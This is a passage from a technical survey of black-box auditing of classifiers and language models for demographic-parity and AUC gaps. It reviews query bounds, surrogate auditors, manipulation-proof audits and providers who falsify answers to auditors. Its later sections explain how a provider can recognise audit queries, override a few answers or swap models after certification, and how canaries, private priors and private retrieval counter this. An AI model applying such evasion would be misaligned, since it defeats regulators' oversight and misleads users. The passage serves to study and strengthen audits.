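5. Convert r into an approval rate. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the rate is Φ(r) if the classifier approves the average applicant and 1 − Φ(r) if it refuses.

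The last step works because the applicants' positions, measured at right angles to the boundary, follow a bell curve. The approval rate therefore depends only on how far the average applicant is from the boundary and on which side.

Suppose there are two features. For group A, the boundary crosses the axes at 1.5 and 2 standard deviations, so r = 1.2. For group B, it crosses them at 1.05 and 1.4, so r = 0.84. If the classifier approves the average applicant in both groups, the approval rates are Φ(1.2) = 88.5 percent and Φ(0.84) = 80.0 percent, a gap of 8.5 points.

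An axis that runs parallel to the boundary never crosses it, so the auditor needs a rule for when to stop searching. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, the auditor first queries two points on every axis, 14.6 standard deviations either side of the average applicant. If both points on every axis get the same answer, the boundary must be at least 3.3 standard deviations from the average applicant, so nearly everyone in the group gets the same decision and the auditor can stop. Otherwise the auditor searches each axis out to about 177,000 standard deviations and ignores any crossing beyond that, because it would hardly affect r.

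Yan and Zhang give an explicit query count, including constants, so we can compare it directly with random sampling. The totals below are for 20 features and both groups together.

| Permitted error ε | Random sampling, 95% confidence | Axis searches, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 738 | 1,002 |
| 0.01 | 73,778 | 1,242 |

Random sampling now needs fewer queries than learning in the first row, although the rough formula gave the opposite result. In the second row, the axis searches need about a sixtieth as many queries as random sampling, and their error bound holds with certainty instead of 95 percent confidence.

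That certainty depends on the assumptions. No applicant has an income 177,000 standard deviations above the average, and a real application form would probably reject such a value. If the boundary bends anywhere between the real applicants and the crossings, the method returns a wrong rate with no indication of the error. Random sampling would still work, because it queries only the kind of applicant the rate describes.

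### When choosing queries cannot help much

An auditor who uses whichever of the two methods needs fewer queries will make on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) of them, up to logarithmic factors. Yan and Zhang prove that no method, randomised or not, can improve on this order for linear classifiers and Gaussian features.

In the proof, one group consists of identical applicants whom the classifier refuses. The other group's approval rate depends only on the length of the classifier's vector of d weights. The weights are random, drawn at one of two slightly different scales, and the auditor has to find out which. Even if each query returned the applicant's exact score instead of a decision, it would reveal only one new component of the vector. Distinguishing the two scales takes on the order of 1/ε² components, unless the auditor makes d queries and learns the whole vector. So at high precision, estimating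 the gap takes about as many queries as learning the classifier.

The proof rules out only auditors who make fewer than min(d, 1/ε²)/102,400 queries. For a classifier with d = 20 features, that threshold is below one query, so the proof rules out nothing. It describes how the number of queries needed grows when d is very large.

A second theorem covers every model class with a VC dimension of at least 1,600 and every ε up to 1/40. For some distribution of applicants and some classifier in the class, every auditor who makes fewer than order min(VC dimension, 1/ε²) queries has an error above ε with probability greater than 1/8. The construction again uses applicants whom the class can label in every possible way. A biased coin decides each label, and the auditor must find out whether it slightly favours approval or refusal. Each new applicant's label is another toss of the same coin, so the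 auditor gains nothing by choosing which applicant to query next.

Random sampling is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case when the VC dimension is far above 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, that threshold is 10,000, and large neural networks almost certainly have VC dimensions far above it. Real models may be easier to audit than the worst case, but the auditor needs some reason to think so.

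Yan and Zhang's experiments give only weak evidence on this point. They audited logistic regression models trained on the COMPAS reoffending data and on student records, using 20 to 120 answers. For each method of choosing queries, they drew 500 classifiers that agreed with the answers and averaged how far those classifiers' gaps were from the true gap. One of the two active methods usually did better than random queries, but neither was consistently the best. This measure also leaves out the simplest estimate, which counts approvals among the randomly queried applicants.

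### Fourier coefficients instead of a copy

The methods so far assume a known model class. In *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) drop that assumption for classifiers with n yes-or-no features. They object to learning a copy of the model before auditing it, because the copy's mistakes have a larger effect when a group is small.

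Their auditor estimates three properties:

- the parity gap
- robustness, measured by how often a random disturbance of the input changes the decision
- individual fairness, measured by how often two similar applicants get different decisions

All three depend on the classifier's Fourier coefficients. Write each feature and each decision as +1 or −1. For a set S of features, let χ_S(x) be the product of the features in S. Every classifier is then a weighted sum of these products:

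f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), summed over all sets S

If all combinations of features are equally likely, the coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x), which measures how closely the decision f(x) follows the product χ_S(x). For other distributions, Ajarra and colleagues use an adjusted set of products.

When the two groups are equally likely, the parity gap is a single coefficient. Let S contain only the group feature, coded as +1 for group A and −1 for group B. The coefficient is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x), which equals half the average decision in group A minus half the average decision in group B. Since decisions are ±1, this is the difference between the two approval rates.

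Robustness involves all the coefficients. If a disturbance flips each feature independently with probability ρ, the chance that it changes the decision is

½ − ½ Σ (1 − 2ρ)^|S| f̂(S)²

where |S| is the number of features in S. Two classifiers from the discussion of monotonicity show the range. The one that looks only at whether the applicant has a job has one non-zero coefficient, on a set of size 1, so at ρ = 0.1 its decision changes 10 percent of the time. The one that approves whenever the number of favourable features is odd also has one non-zero coefficient, but on the set of all 20 features. Its decision changes 49 percent of the time, almost as often as a coin flip.

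With 20 features there are about a million coefficients, but their squares add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can be as large as 0.1. An algorithm that Goldreich and Levin published in 1989 finds the large ones. It divides the coefficients by whether their sets contain the first feature, and estimates the sum of squares in each half from pairs of applications that agree on all the other features. It then discards any part whose sum is small, splits the remaining parts by the second feature, and so on.

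Ajarra and colleagues state an upper bound of order ln(1/δ)/ε² samples for the parity gap, ignoring further logarithmic factors. This is no better than random sampling, which is expected because the gap is an average over random applicants.

For robustness and individual fairness, they state a smaller bound, of order √ln(1/δ)/ε. This seems too low to hold for every classifier. Suppose we build a classifier by tossing a biased coin once for each combination of features, where the coin approves with probability either 25 percent or a few ε more. The two resulting classifiers differ in robustness by a similar amount, and each new query reveals only one more toss. Telling the coins apart takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, so a method that needs only on the order of 1/ε must rely on some further condition.

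### Surrogates for a model of unknown type

A language model reads free text rather than a short list of yes-or-no features, and it belongs to no simple known class. In *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026), the auditor trains small models, called surrogates, to imitate the audited one. The method, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), is for models that give each text a score, such as the probability that a comment is toxic.

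The audit estimates a gap in ranking quality instead of approval rates. A group's AUC is the probability that the model gives a random toxic comment about the group a higher score than a random harmless one, and the gap is the difference between two groups' AUCs. The auditor needs a pool of texts with correct labels, but only requests for the model's scores count as queries.

After a few initial queries, each round has three steps.

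1. The auditor trains two surrogates to stay within 0.01 of the audited model's score on every text queried so far. One makes the gap over the pool as large as it can, and the other makes it as small as it can.
2. The two gaps form an interval, and its midpoint is the estimate.
3. The auditor queries the 16 texts on which the two surrogates disagree most.

This adapts Yan and Zhang's use of the version space. The surrogates are versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

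Hartmann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, running each audit 20 times. The first task was detecting toxicity in about 50,000 comments from news sites (CivilComments). They built the audited model from HateBERT and corrupted its training labels to create an AUC gap of about 0.14. In the second task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025, read 50,000 short biographies (Bias in Bios) and scored how likely each person was to be a professor. The gap between men and women was between 0.02 and 0.045.

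The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over the 20 runs to fall below 0.02. Stratified sampling draws texts at random but keeps each group's share the same as in the pool.

| Method | CivilComments | Bias in Bios |
|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 144 | 340 |
| Surrogates, but with stratified random queries | 457 | 512 |
| Stratified random sampling alone | 5,956 | 1,748 |

BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on CivilComments and 5 times fewer on Bias in Bios. Most of this reduction comes from the surrogates. Adding them to random queries cuts the number by a factor of 13 on CivilComments and 3.4 on Bias in Bios, and choosing the queries actively reduces it further by factors of about 3.2 and 1.5.

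The factor of 41 is also uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the 5,956 runs from 1,268 to 7,652. On the biographies, BAFA's average error was higher than that of stratified sampling after 100 queries (0.098 against 0.058) but lower after 250 (0.022 against 0.043).

Hartmann and colleagues also report results for a looser target of 0.05. But the true gap on the biographies is at most 0.045, so an auditor could meet that target there by reporting a gap of zero without sending any queries.

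Fewer queries don't necessarily make an audit cheaper. Each run took several hours on a modern graphics processor, mostly to train the surrogates. If the audited model is cheap to query, sending it a few thousand extra texts may cost less than training surrogates.

### Whether the interval is a guarantee

The interval would be certain to contain the true gap if the audited model were one of the permitted surrogates and the training found the largest and smallest possible gaps. Neither condition is likely to hold for a commercial language model.

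The auditor's interval can be wrong when the model is outside the surrogate class. Suppose every surrogate for the loan classifier approves all applicants above some income. The real classifier does too, with a cut-off of $40,000, except that it rejects everyone in group B who earns more than $80,000, which is 10 percent of the group. The surrogates disagree only about applicants near the cut-off, so the auditor queries only those, and the interval soon shrinks to a fraction of a point but is wrong by 10 points. More queries near the cut-off won't help, because the surrogates all approve the high earners in group B. Random queries would find the rejections quickly.

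A much richer surrogate class would avoid this problem, but the true range of possible gaps would then be very wide. A network with 110 million parameters can probably match a few hundred scores and still give almost any scores to the remaining texts. The narrow intervals in the experiments must therefore partly reflect where a short training run happens to end, and an interval is too narrow if training stops before reaching the extremes.

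The measured coverage fits this account. The interval contained the true gap in 95 percent of rounds on CivilComments, where the surrogate and the audited model are related, but in only 33 percent with GPT-4.1-mini. A variant that also uses Bayesian optimisation to choose queries reached 99.9 and 37 percent. Misses were usually small, and the average miss over all rounds was about 0.01, but that is between a fifth and a half of the gap the auditor was trying to measure.

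Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the interval has no coverage guarantee when the surrogate does not match the audited model, and they recommend treating its width as a rough guide to the error. They also suggest that an auditor might declare noncompliance only if the whole interval lies above the legal limit, but this rule can be no more reliable than the interval itself.

The query counts in the table also don't show when an auditor could stop. Hartmann and colleagues knew the true gap, so they could see when the error fell below 0.02, but an auditor has only the interval. The published algorithm stops when half the interval's width falls below the target, but the experiments didn't use this rule. In tuning runs with the same number of training passes as the CivilComments audit, the final interval was on average 0.18 wide, or ±0.09, although the average error was 0.025. An auditor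 waiting for ±0.02 would often have needed well over 144 queries.

### Weighting the answers

An auditor can use a surrogate to choose queries without trusting it for the estimate. Kossen and colleagues proposed such a method, active testing, in 2021 for cases where labelling test examples is expensive. The surrogate sets the probability of drawing each input, and the auditor then corrects the estimate for the uneven probabilities.

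Suppose the pool contains N inputs and the auditor draws input i with probability qᵢ. Each answer gets weight 1/(N·qᵢ), so an answer from an input twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much. The expected value of the weighted average then equals the violation rate over the pool, as long as every input has some chance of being drawn.

Suppose the chatbot leaks an address on 100 of 10,000 prompts, a rate of 1 percent. A surrogate flags 1,000 prompts as suspicious, and 90 of the 100 leaks are among them. The auditor takes half the draws from the flagged prompts and half from the rest. An answer to a flagged prompt has weight 0.2 and any other answer has weight 1.8. The expected estimate is

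0.5 × (90/1,000) × 0.2 + 0.5 × (10/9,000) × 1.8 = 0.009 + 0.001 = 1 percent

Now suppose the surrogate is useless, and the flagged prompts contain only 10 leaks, the same share as the rest. The same calculation gives 0.001 + 0.009, again 1 percent. The poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Bernstein's inequality shows how many queries are enough to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point with 95 percent confidence. It uses the variance of the answers, while Hoeffding's uses the worst-case variance.

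| How the auditor draws prompts | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | about 3,400 |
| With the good surrogate | about 1,800 |
| With the useless surrogate | about 5,700 |

These figures are for an auditor who already knows the variance. Estimating it from the answers takes somewhat more queries. The reduction in queries is modest compared with BAFA's, but the estimate doesn't depend on whether the audited model resembles the surrogate.

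BAFA's answers can't be reweighted in this way because it always takes the texts with the most disagreement, so most of the pool has no chance of being drawn in a given round. Hartmann and colleagues included a baseline, power sampling, that draws borderline texts more often, and it needed 8,436 queries on CivilComments. But they computed the AUC gap from this sample without correcting for the uneven draws, so some of the baseline's error is probably bias. Their experiments therefore don't show how BAFA compares with a properly weighted sample.

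## Guarantees that survive a change of model after the audit

A lender can pass an honest audit of its loan classifier and install a more profitable classifier the next day. If the auditor might send the old applications again, the lender will pick a replacement that gives the same answers to all of them. Yan and Zhang study how to choose queries so that no such replacement can have a parity gap very different from that of the audited classifier. They assume the lender answers each query with the classifier it is running at the time.

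Let S be the set of queried applications and H the model class. The version space contains every model in H that the lender could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers on S. An estimate is manipulation-proof if it is within ε of the gap of every model in the version space.

Such an estimate exists exactly when the spread, the largest gap in the version space minus the smallest, is at most 2ε. The midpoint between those two gaps is then within ε of every gap. If the spread is larger, no single number is within ε of both extremes. The guarantee covers only replacements in H, so it fails if the lender declares a linear classifier and later installs a neural network.

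### A game between auditor and adversary

Yan and Zhang find the best deterministic audit by treating it as a game. In each round the auditor names an applicant and an adversary announces the decision, which must be consistent with at least one classifier that fits the earlier answers. The game ends when the spread is at most 2ε. Let V be the set of classifiers still in play, and V[x, y] those in V that give applicant x the decision y. If both sides play as well as possible, the number of queries still to come is

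- Cost(V) = 0, if the spread of V is at most 2ε
- Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]), otherwise

For a small example, suppose the lender refuses everyone in group B and approves only those in group A at or above some income cut-off. Group A has five equally common income levels, so there are six possible classifiers, which approve the top 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 levels and have gaps of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. The auditor wants an estimate within 10 points, so the game ends when the spread is at most 20. The classifiers consistent with any set of answers are consecutive in this order.

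| Classifiers left | Spread in points | Best query splits them into | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 or 20 | no query needed | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 60 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 80 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 100 | 3 and 3 | 2 |

The auditor starts with the middle income level. If the lender approves it, the possible gaps are 60, 80 and 100. The auditor then queries the second-lowest level. If the lender approves that level too, 80 and 100 remain, so the auditor reports 90. If the lender refuses it, only 60 remains. Starting with the lowest level would be a mistake, because a refusal would leave five classifiers and the audit could take three queries in all.

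Identifying the exact classifier would also take three queries, since two yes-or-no answers can't separate six possibilities. If the lender could approve any combination of levels, the auditor would need four queries, because each unqueried level can move the gap by 20 points and the auditor can leave only one unqueried. The difference grows with the number of levels. With 1,000 levels and ε of one point, the cut-off class takes six queries and the unrestricted class takes 980.

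Yan and Zhang prove that an auditor who follows the recursion needs at most Cost(H) queries. No deterministic auditor can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer, because the adversary can then always choose answers that fit two classifiers whose gaps differ by more than 2ε.

### Measuring a gap and holding it in place

If an auditor uses no randomness and its estimate is within ε of the true gap for every classifier in H, the audit is automatically manipulation-proof. Suppose the audited model is replaced by another classifier in H that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. The auditor would have sent the replacement the same queries and reached the same estimate, so that estimate is also within ε of the replacement's gap. The axis searches described earlier therefore also protect against a switch to any other linear classifier with the same answers.

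In Yan and Zhang's example, the n free points are the types of applicant in group A that the lender can treat however it likes. Random sampling greatly reduces the number of queries needed to estimate the gap, but it doesn't make the gap any harder to change afterwards. With a million types, the auditor can estimate the gap to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence using 738 random queries. To guarantee that the gap stays within 5 points of the auditor's estimate after the audit, the auditor must query 900,000 types, however it chooses them, because the lender can approve or refuse all the others at will.

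In a small class, a moderately larger random sample is enough. Suppose the gap in the sample is within ε of the true gap for every classifier in H at once. Two classifiers that give the same answers on the sample have the same sample gap, so both true gaps lie within ε of it. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes

ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

applicants from each group. With 1,000 possible classifiers and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 4,239 per group, less than three times the 1,476 needed to estimate the gap of a single classifier. The fixed query lists described earlier, of order ln|H|/ε² applicants, give Yan and Zhang's first bound on Cost(H).

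Active learning can do better when similar classifiers disagree about only a few applicants. Yan and Zhang's second bound on Cost(H) is of order θ ln|H| ln(1/ε), where θ is the disagreement coefficient. It is defined using the classifiers that differ from a given one on at most a fraction r of applicants, and the share of applicants on whom at least two of these classifiers disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this share to r, for r of at least ε. For income cut-offs it is about 2, because a cut-off can move by r in either direction. For free points it is about 1/ε (if n is large), because a classifier can differ from the given one on any small set of types, and together those sets include all applicants.

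### Guess, build a query set, then check

For a large class, the recursion has to evaluate a huge number of version spaces. Yan and Zhang prove that even approximating Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3 ln|H| is computationally hard. An algorithm that achieved this approximation in time polynomial in |H|, the number of applicants and 1/ε would imply much faster algorithms for every problem in NP than most computer scientists think possible.

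Their proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets from a given list that together contain every element. The proof creates a classifier for each element and an applicant for each set, and the classifier approves the applicant exactly when the element is in the set. It adds one classifier that refuses everyone, and makes ε so small that no other classifier has a gap close enough to be confused with it. If the lender uses this classifier, every answer is a refusal, and each one rules out only the classifiers whose elements are in that applicant's set. The auditor can't stop until the chosen sets contain every element, so planning the shortest audit means finding a smallest cover. (Some additional applicants keep the audit short when an answer is an approval.)

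Yan and Zhang therefore give an approximate method that uses two training routines. One is an online learner, which proposes a classifier, revises it after each mistake, and makes at most M mistakes. The other is a constrained trainer, which fits one set of labelled applicants as well as possible while getting every label in another set right.

1. The learner proposes a classifier as a guess at the lender's.
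2. The auditor builds a query set T without contacting the lender. Among the classifiers that agree with the guess on T, the trainer finds the two with the largest and smallest gaps. If these gaps differ by more than 2ε, the auditor adds applicants on whom at least one of the two disagrees with the guess, and repeats the step.
3. The auditor queries the lender on T. If every answer matches the guess, the auditor reports the midpoint of the two gaps and stops. Otherwise the learner uses the answers to revise its guess, and the auditor returns to step 2.

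The trainer can find the extreme gaps by solving a classification problem. To find the largest gap in favour of group A, it labels everyone in A "approve" and everyone in B "refuse", weights the groups equally, and fits these labels while matching the guess on T.

The final guess can be wrong about most applicants, as long as it is right on T. One possible learner takes a majority vote of all classifiers that fit the answers so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so M is at most log₂|H|.

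With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of queries is at most of order

Cost(H) × M × ln(|H|M/δ) × ln(number of applicants)

With about 1,000 income cut-offs, 1,000 applicants and δ = 0.05, the factors after Cost(H) multiply to about 840. Cost(H) is 6 at an ε of one point, which brings the bound to about 5,000. This is more than the number of applicants, so the bound only describes how the method scales. In Yan and Zhang's experiments on small datasets, the method left a smaller spread than random sampling or active learning for the same number of queries.

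The estimate is manipulation-proof only if the trainer finds the two extremes. For many classes, no fast method always finds them. If the trainer misses one, the audit stops too soon. Hartmann and colleagues' surrogates have the same weakness.

### Models that can fit any answers

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a provider whose model class contains every possible function. They keep the sign of the gap, so it runs from −100 to 100 points and the spread can be as large as 200. After any audit of a finite pool of applicants, the spread is

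share of group A not queried + share of group B not queried

If a lender changes its model after an audit but keeps its answers to the auditor's queries, the gap in approval rates between groups A and B can still vary widely. The lender can approve everyone in group A it wasn't asked about and refuse everyone like that in group B, or do the reverse. The difference between the two resulting gaps is the fraction of group A not queried plus the fraction of group B not queried, whatever the lender answered. After queries about 10 percent of each group, that difference is still 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, or 180 percentage points.

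The auditor can therefore choose only how many applicants to query from each group. Random sampling can use the same numbers, so no strategy, active or not, can leave a smaller spread than random sampling with the best split between the groups. The same limit applies to an auditor who knows nothing about the model class, because every function is then possible.

Godinot and colleagues also analyse lenders that can approve at most m applicants. Suppose m is 50, with 300 people in group A and 700 in group B. Before any queries, the spread is 50/300 + 50/700, or 23.8 points. If the auditor finds 40 of the approvals, the lender can approve at most 10 more and the spread is at most 4.8 points. Searching for the approvals is therefore much better than sampling at random. But if m is 900, the lender can still approve all the remaining applicants in either group after 100 queries, so the formula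 for unlimited models applies again.

Real model classes lie between these extremes. To measure where, Godinot and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. Give m applicants labels σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the classifier h in the class that matches them best:

R = average over coin tosses of max over h of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)

If R = 1, the class can fit any labels. If R = 0.2, its best classifier gets 60 percent of the coin tosses right on average. To manipulate the audit, the lender also has to fit arbitrary labels, giving the old answers on S and approving only one group everywhere else. Godinot and colleagues prove the connection between R and manipulation at the extremes and test it in between.

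The experiments covered linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, with about 500 combinations of settings. The three datasets contained 395 students, 6,172 COMPAS defendants and 22,268 people from an income survey. The auditor queried a random 10 percent of each dataset, and the reported spread is an average over 15 such audits.

The spread rose with capacity on all three datasets. On the student and income data, the most flexible classes came close to the maximum spread. On COMPAS, no class had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was weaker. Linear models and perceptrons left very little spread on the two larger datasets, whatever their settings. The most accurate settings on those datasets also had fairly low capacity and a spread near zero, so a provider that only wants an accurate model may be easy to hold to its audited gap.

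A provider that wants more freedom to change its model after the audit can declare a more flexible class instead. Godinot and colleagues compare the best test accuracy in the most manipulable class with the best in the most accurate class. The accuracy loss from choosing the most manipulable class was below 1 percent in every case except trees and linear models on the student data. They conclude that a provider using large-capacity models can always game the audit without losing much accuracy.

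But the accuracy figure describes the best classifier in the flexible class, while the spread describes the most extreme ones. A classifier that approves nearly all unqueried applicants from one group and nearly none from the other would predict loan repayment poorly. So the experiment shows that a provider can make its gap hard to estimate while losing little accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy an unfair replacement would lose. A more informative spread would include only replacements accurate enough for the lender to want.

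### Which updates keep the gap

A provider may also update its model for ordinary reasons and want to preserve the audited property. In *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask which updates preserve it, even if the new model belongs to a different class from the old one. They call the set of models the provider might move to the strategic class, F. The prospect class contains the members of F whose gap is within ε of the audited gap (or of the closest gap that F can achieve).

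Weak auditing requires the auditor to find one model in the prospect class, while strong auditing requires the auditor to describe the whole class, so that the provider knows all its acceptable updates. A small spread isn't enough for strong auditing, because an auditor who has found a single acceptable model has a spread of zero but may have missed all the others.

Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension to measure the complexity of F (SP stands for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity). Like the VC dimension, it counts ways of labelling applicants, but it counts labellings that produce the same gap between the groups as one. For example, straight lines in the plane can label three applicants in all eight ways, provided the three points are not collinear. If two of the applicants are in group A and one is in group B, the eight labellings produce only five gaps: −100,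 −50, 0, 50 and 100 points. The VC dimension is 3 and the SP dimension is log₂ 5, or about 2.3.

Ajarra and Basu state that weak auditing needs a number of labelled applicants at least of order SP(F)/ε². Their upper bound, when a share α of the sample comes from one group, is

32 / (α(1 − α)ε²) × max{ ln(2/δ), 2 SP(F) ln(32e/ε²) }

up to a constant factor. For lines in the plane, with equal groups and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2.5 million. Estimating the gap of one fixed model to the same accuracy takes 2,952 applicants in total and involves no dimension at all.

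Searching for a replacement takes extra applicants because the sample has to be accurate for every candidate at once, as in training. However, the auditor doesn't need to query the lender about most of these applicants. The auditor can run the candidates on a large file of applications that doesn't include the lender's decisions, and query the lender only to estimate the lender's own gap.

For strong auditing of an infinite class F, Ajarra and Basu draw models at random from F and estimate the fraction that are acceptable. They acknowledge that the distribution they draw from is largely arbitrary, although it affects the result. In their experiments, the audited model was a logistic regression and the possible replacements were neural networks or random forests. With 1,000 applicants, the error in the gap was 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on student records, and the estimated fraction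 was off by at most half a percentage point. The method may help a provider that discloses its planned update, but it doesn't stop a provider from switching models secretly.

The theory also seems to contain a mistake. According to Lemma 3 in the paper's preprint, if a class has VC dimension d, then d applicants whom it can label in every possible way can't all belong to the same group. One counterexample is the class of all models that refuse everyone except possibly two particular applicants in group A. Its VC dimension is 2, and those two applicants are the only pair it can label in all four ways. Yan and Zhang's n free points are a larger counterexample.

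The error in the proof occurs when it adds an applicant from the other group. It assumes that the class can approve or refuse this applicant without changing the other decisions, but nothing in the lemma guarantees that. The proof of the lower bound on weak auditing uses the lemma to pick two applicants from different groups, so as written it doesn't cover classes where the assumption fails. Assuming also that the class can freely label a largest possible set containing members of both groups would repair that step.

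The preprint's formula for the SP dimension is also doubtful. For one applicant from each group, it gives two distinct behaviours, but three gaps are possible (−100, 0 and 100 points). The numerical bounds are therefore best treated as provisional.

### Testing again after an update

Repeated testing with fresh random queries often takes fewer queries than fixing the gap in advance with one query set. The manipulation-proof guarantee holds only while the lender's model gives the same answers to the old applications, and an auditor who can resend those applications to check can usually send new ones instead. Monthly tests for a year need 2,470 random applicants from each group per test to keep all twelve estimates of the gap within 5 points with 95 percent confidence. The total is about 59,000 queries, compared with 900,000 to fix the gap in the example with a million free types, and the tests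 require no assumption about the model class. For a class as simple as income cut-offs, the fixed query set is far smaller and clearly better.

Large language models are so flexible that the auditor can rarely assume a narrow class. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests for changes instead of trying to rule them out. The auditor first records how the certified model behaves on a set of prompts. Later, the auditor sends prompts to the deployed model one at a time, compares the two models' outputs, and raises an alarm if the evidence shows behaviour has shifted too far.

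Such a test can reveal a change only after it has happened, and the provider can run a different model between tests, so the tests should be frequent and unannounced.

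## Providers that answer auditors and users differently

Unannounced tests help only if the provider can't tell them from ordinary use. A provider that recognises the auditor, for instance by the account sending the queries, can answer from a more compliant model than the one its users get. Every bound so far assumes this doesn't happen.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, describe the situation as a game with three steps.

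1. The auditor sends a set of queries, S.
2. The provider works out what its deployed model would answer, changes some of the answers so that the set looks compliant, and returns the result.
3. The auditor sees only the returned answers and has to judge both whether they comply with the rule and whether they are honest.

The provider sees all of S before it answers anything, which is the worst case for the auditor. It is also realistic, since regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance.

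Suppose the provider answers the auditor from a compliant model f and its users from another model g. The auditor sees exactly what an honest provider that gives everyone f would have shown, so the answers alone prove nothing about g. An audit that certifies the honest provider with probability 95 percent therefore certifies the dishonest one with the same probability, whatever g does. In the hidden-violation argument, an auditor with unlimited time could query every input. That would not help here, because g never answers the auditor's queries.

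Cen and Alur hold that black-box audits reflect how a system behaves in practice. This is true only if the provider answers auditors and users the same way, which auditors can't confirm from the answers.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to this game, which Reuters reported in 2025 and which involved Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then returned a smaller share of scam advertisements than the platform as a whole contained.

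### How few false answers are enough

A provider doesn't need a second model, because it can simply override a few answers. If the smaller group in the audit has n_min applicants, changing one answer moves the demographic parity gap by at most 1/n_min. Godinot and colleagues conclude that passing the audit takes at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × n_min

false answers. Suppose the loan classifier has a gap of 15 points, the limit is 10, and the auditor queries 500 applicants from each group. The provider then needs only 25 false answers out of 1,000. If the auditor queries 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, five are enough, since each change in group B moves the gap by a whole point.

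The auditor can catch such lies with canaries, which are queries whose honest answer the auditor already knows, for instance from having sent them as an ordinary user. If the provider falsifies m of n answers and fails to recognise a canary with probability q, then k canaries expose it with probability

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

If a provider gives 25 false answers in 1,000 and never recognises the canaries, an auditor with ten canaries has a 22 percent chance of catching it, and needs 119 for a 95 percent chance. The calculation is the same as for rare violations, with false answers in place of leaks. It also shows the method's limits, because an auditor who could easily get a thousand answers as an ordinary user would not need the official channel.

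### Checking answers against independent labels

An auditor who can't see the answers users get may still know which answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues define an auditor prior as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect, given the task. The auditor rejects the answers as dishonest if they don't fit this set. The prior has to contain the provider's real model, or the auditor would accuse honest providers. It also has to contain at least one fair model, or the auditor could conclude that the provider is unfair without sending a query.

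The second condition makes a public prior useless. A provider that knows the prior can find a fair model in it and answer from that model, so the answers look fair and plausible. This applies to a public benchmark and to the model class that a provider declares in Yan and Zhang's method.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore propose using private labelled data, such as records of which past borrowers repaid their loans and which defaulted. The prior consists of all models whose error on these data is below a threshold τ.

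Suppose the honest loan classifier is wrong about 150 of the 1,000 applicants, and the auditor tolerates 200 errors. The 25 false answers raise the number of errors to at most 175, so the auditor doesn't notice them. With groups of equal size, the full margin of 50 errors is enough to hide 10 points of the gap. The provider can usually hide more by changing the answers it is least sure of, because nearly half of those are wrong anyway and changing them hardly affects the error rate.

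In this theory, detection depends on how far the correct labels are from the nearest set of answers with no gap. If the labels have no gap, this distance is zero, and the auditor never catches a provider that makes the smallest necessary change to its answers. If the distance equals τ, the auditor always catches such a provider, but would also accuse one whose model is fair, because every set of answers without a gap counts as implausible.

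The printed formula for the cases in between has a sign error and can give probabilities above 1. The geometry in the proof gives a detection rate of about 75 percent when the auditor has 100 answers and the distance is a fifth of τ. With 1,000 answers and the same ratio, detection is almost certain.

That conclusion is too optimistic. The proof assumes that the deployed model's answers are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of radius τ around the correct labels. In 1,000 dimensions, half the volume of a ball is in the outermost 0.07 percent of its radius. In effect, the proof assumes that the deployed model only just passes the accuracy check, so a few false answers would make it fail. A model that passes by a wider margin is much harder to catch.

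Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this by falsifying a provider's answers to auditors. They took four published methods for repairing unfair classifiers and applied them only to the audit queries. The provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points between groups, and nearly every method could hide the original gap completely. The experiments used two datasets. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a small neural network predicted attributes such as whether the person was smiling, and the gap was between men and women. On ACSEmployment, which here was US census data for Minnesota in 2018, two kinds of model predicted who had a job, and the gap was between white people and everyone else.

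They then set τ to the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for each task, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. For smiling, the gap that the provider could hide undetected shrank to zero. Smiles are easy to recognise, so all the models had similar accuracy and the threshold was tight. In the other three cases, the provider could hide part of the gap even from the largest audits, although the threshold was strict enough to flag an honest provider whose model was slightly less accurate than the best one.

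### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

The provider in these experiments knows which answers count. Godinot and colleagues take away that knowledge with a protocol they call R²esPIR.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a candidate set C of N inputs, more than the audit needs.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing the answers later.
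3. The auditor picks n inputs at random and retrieves their answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one.
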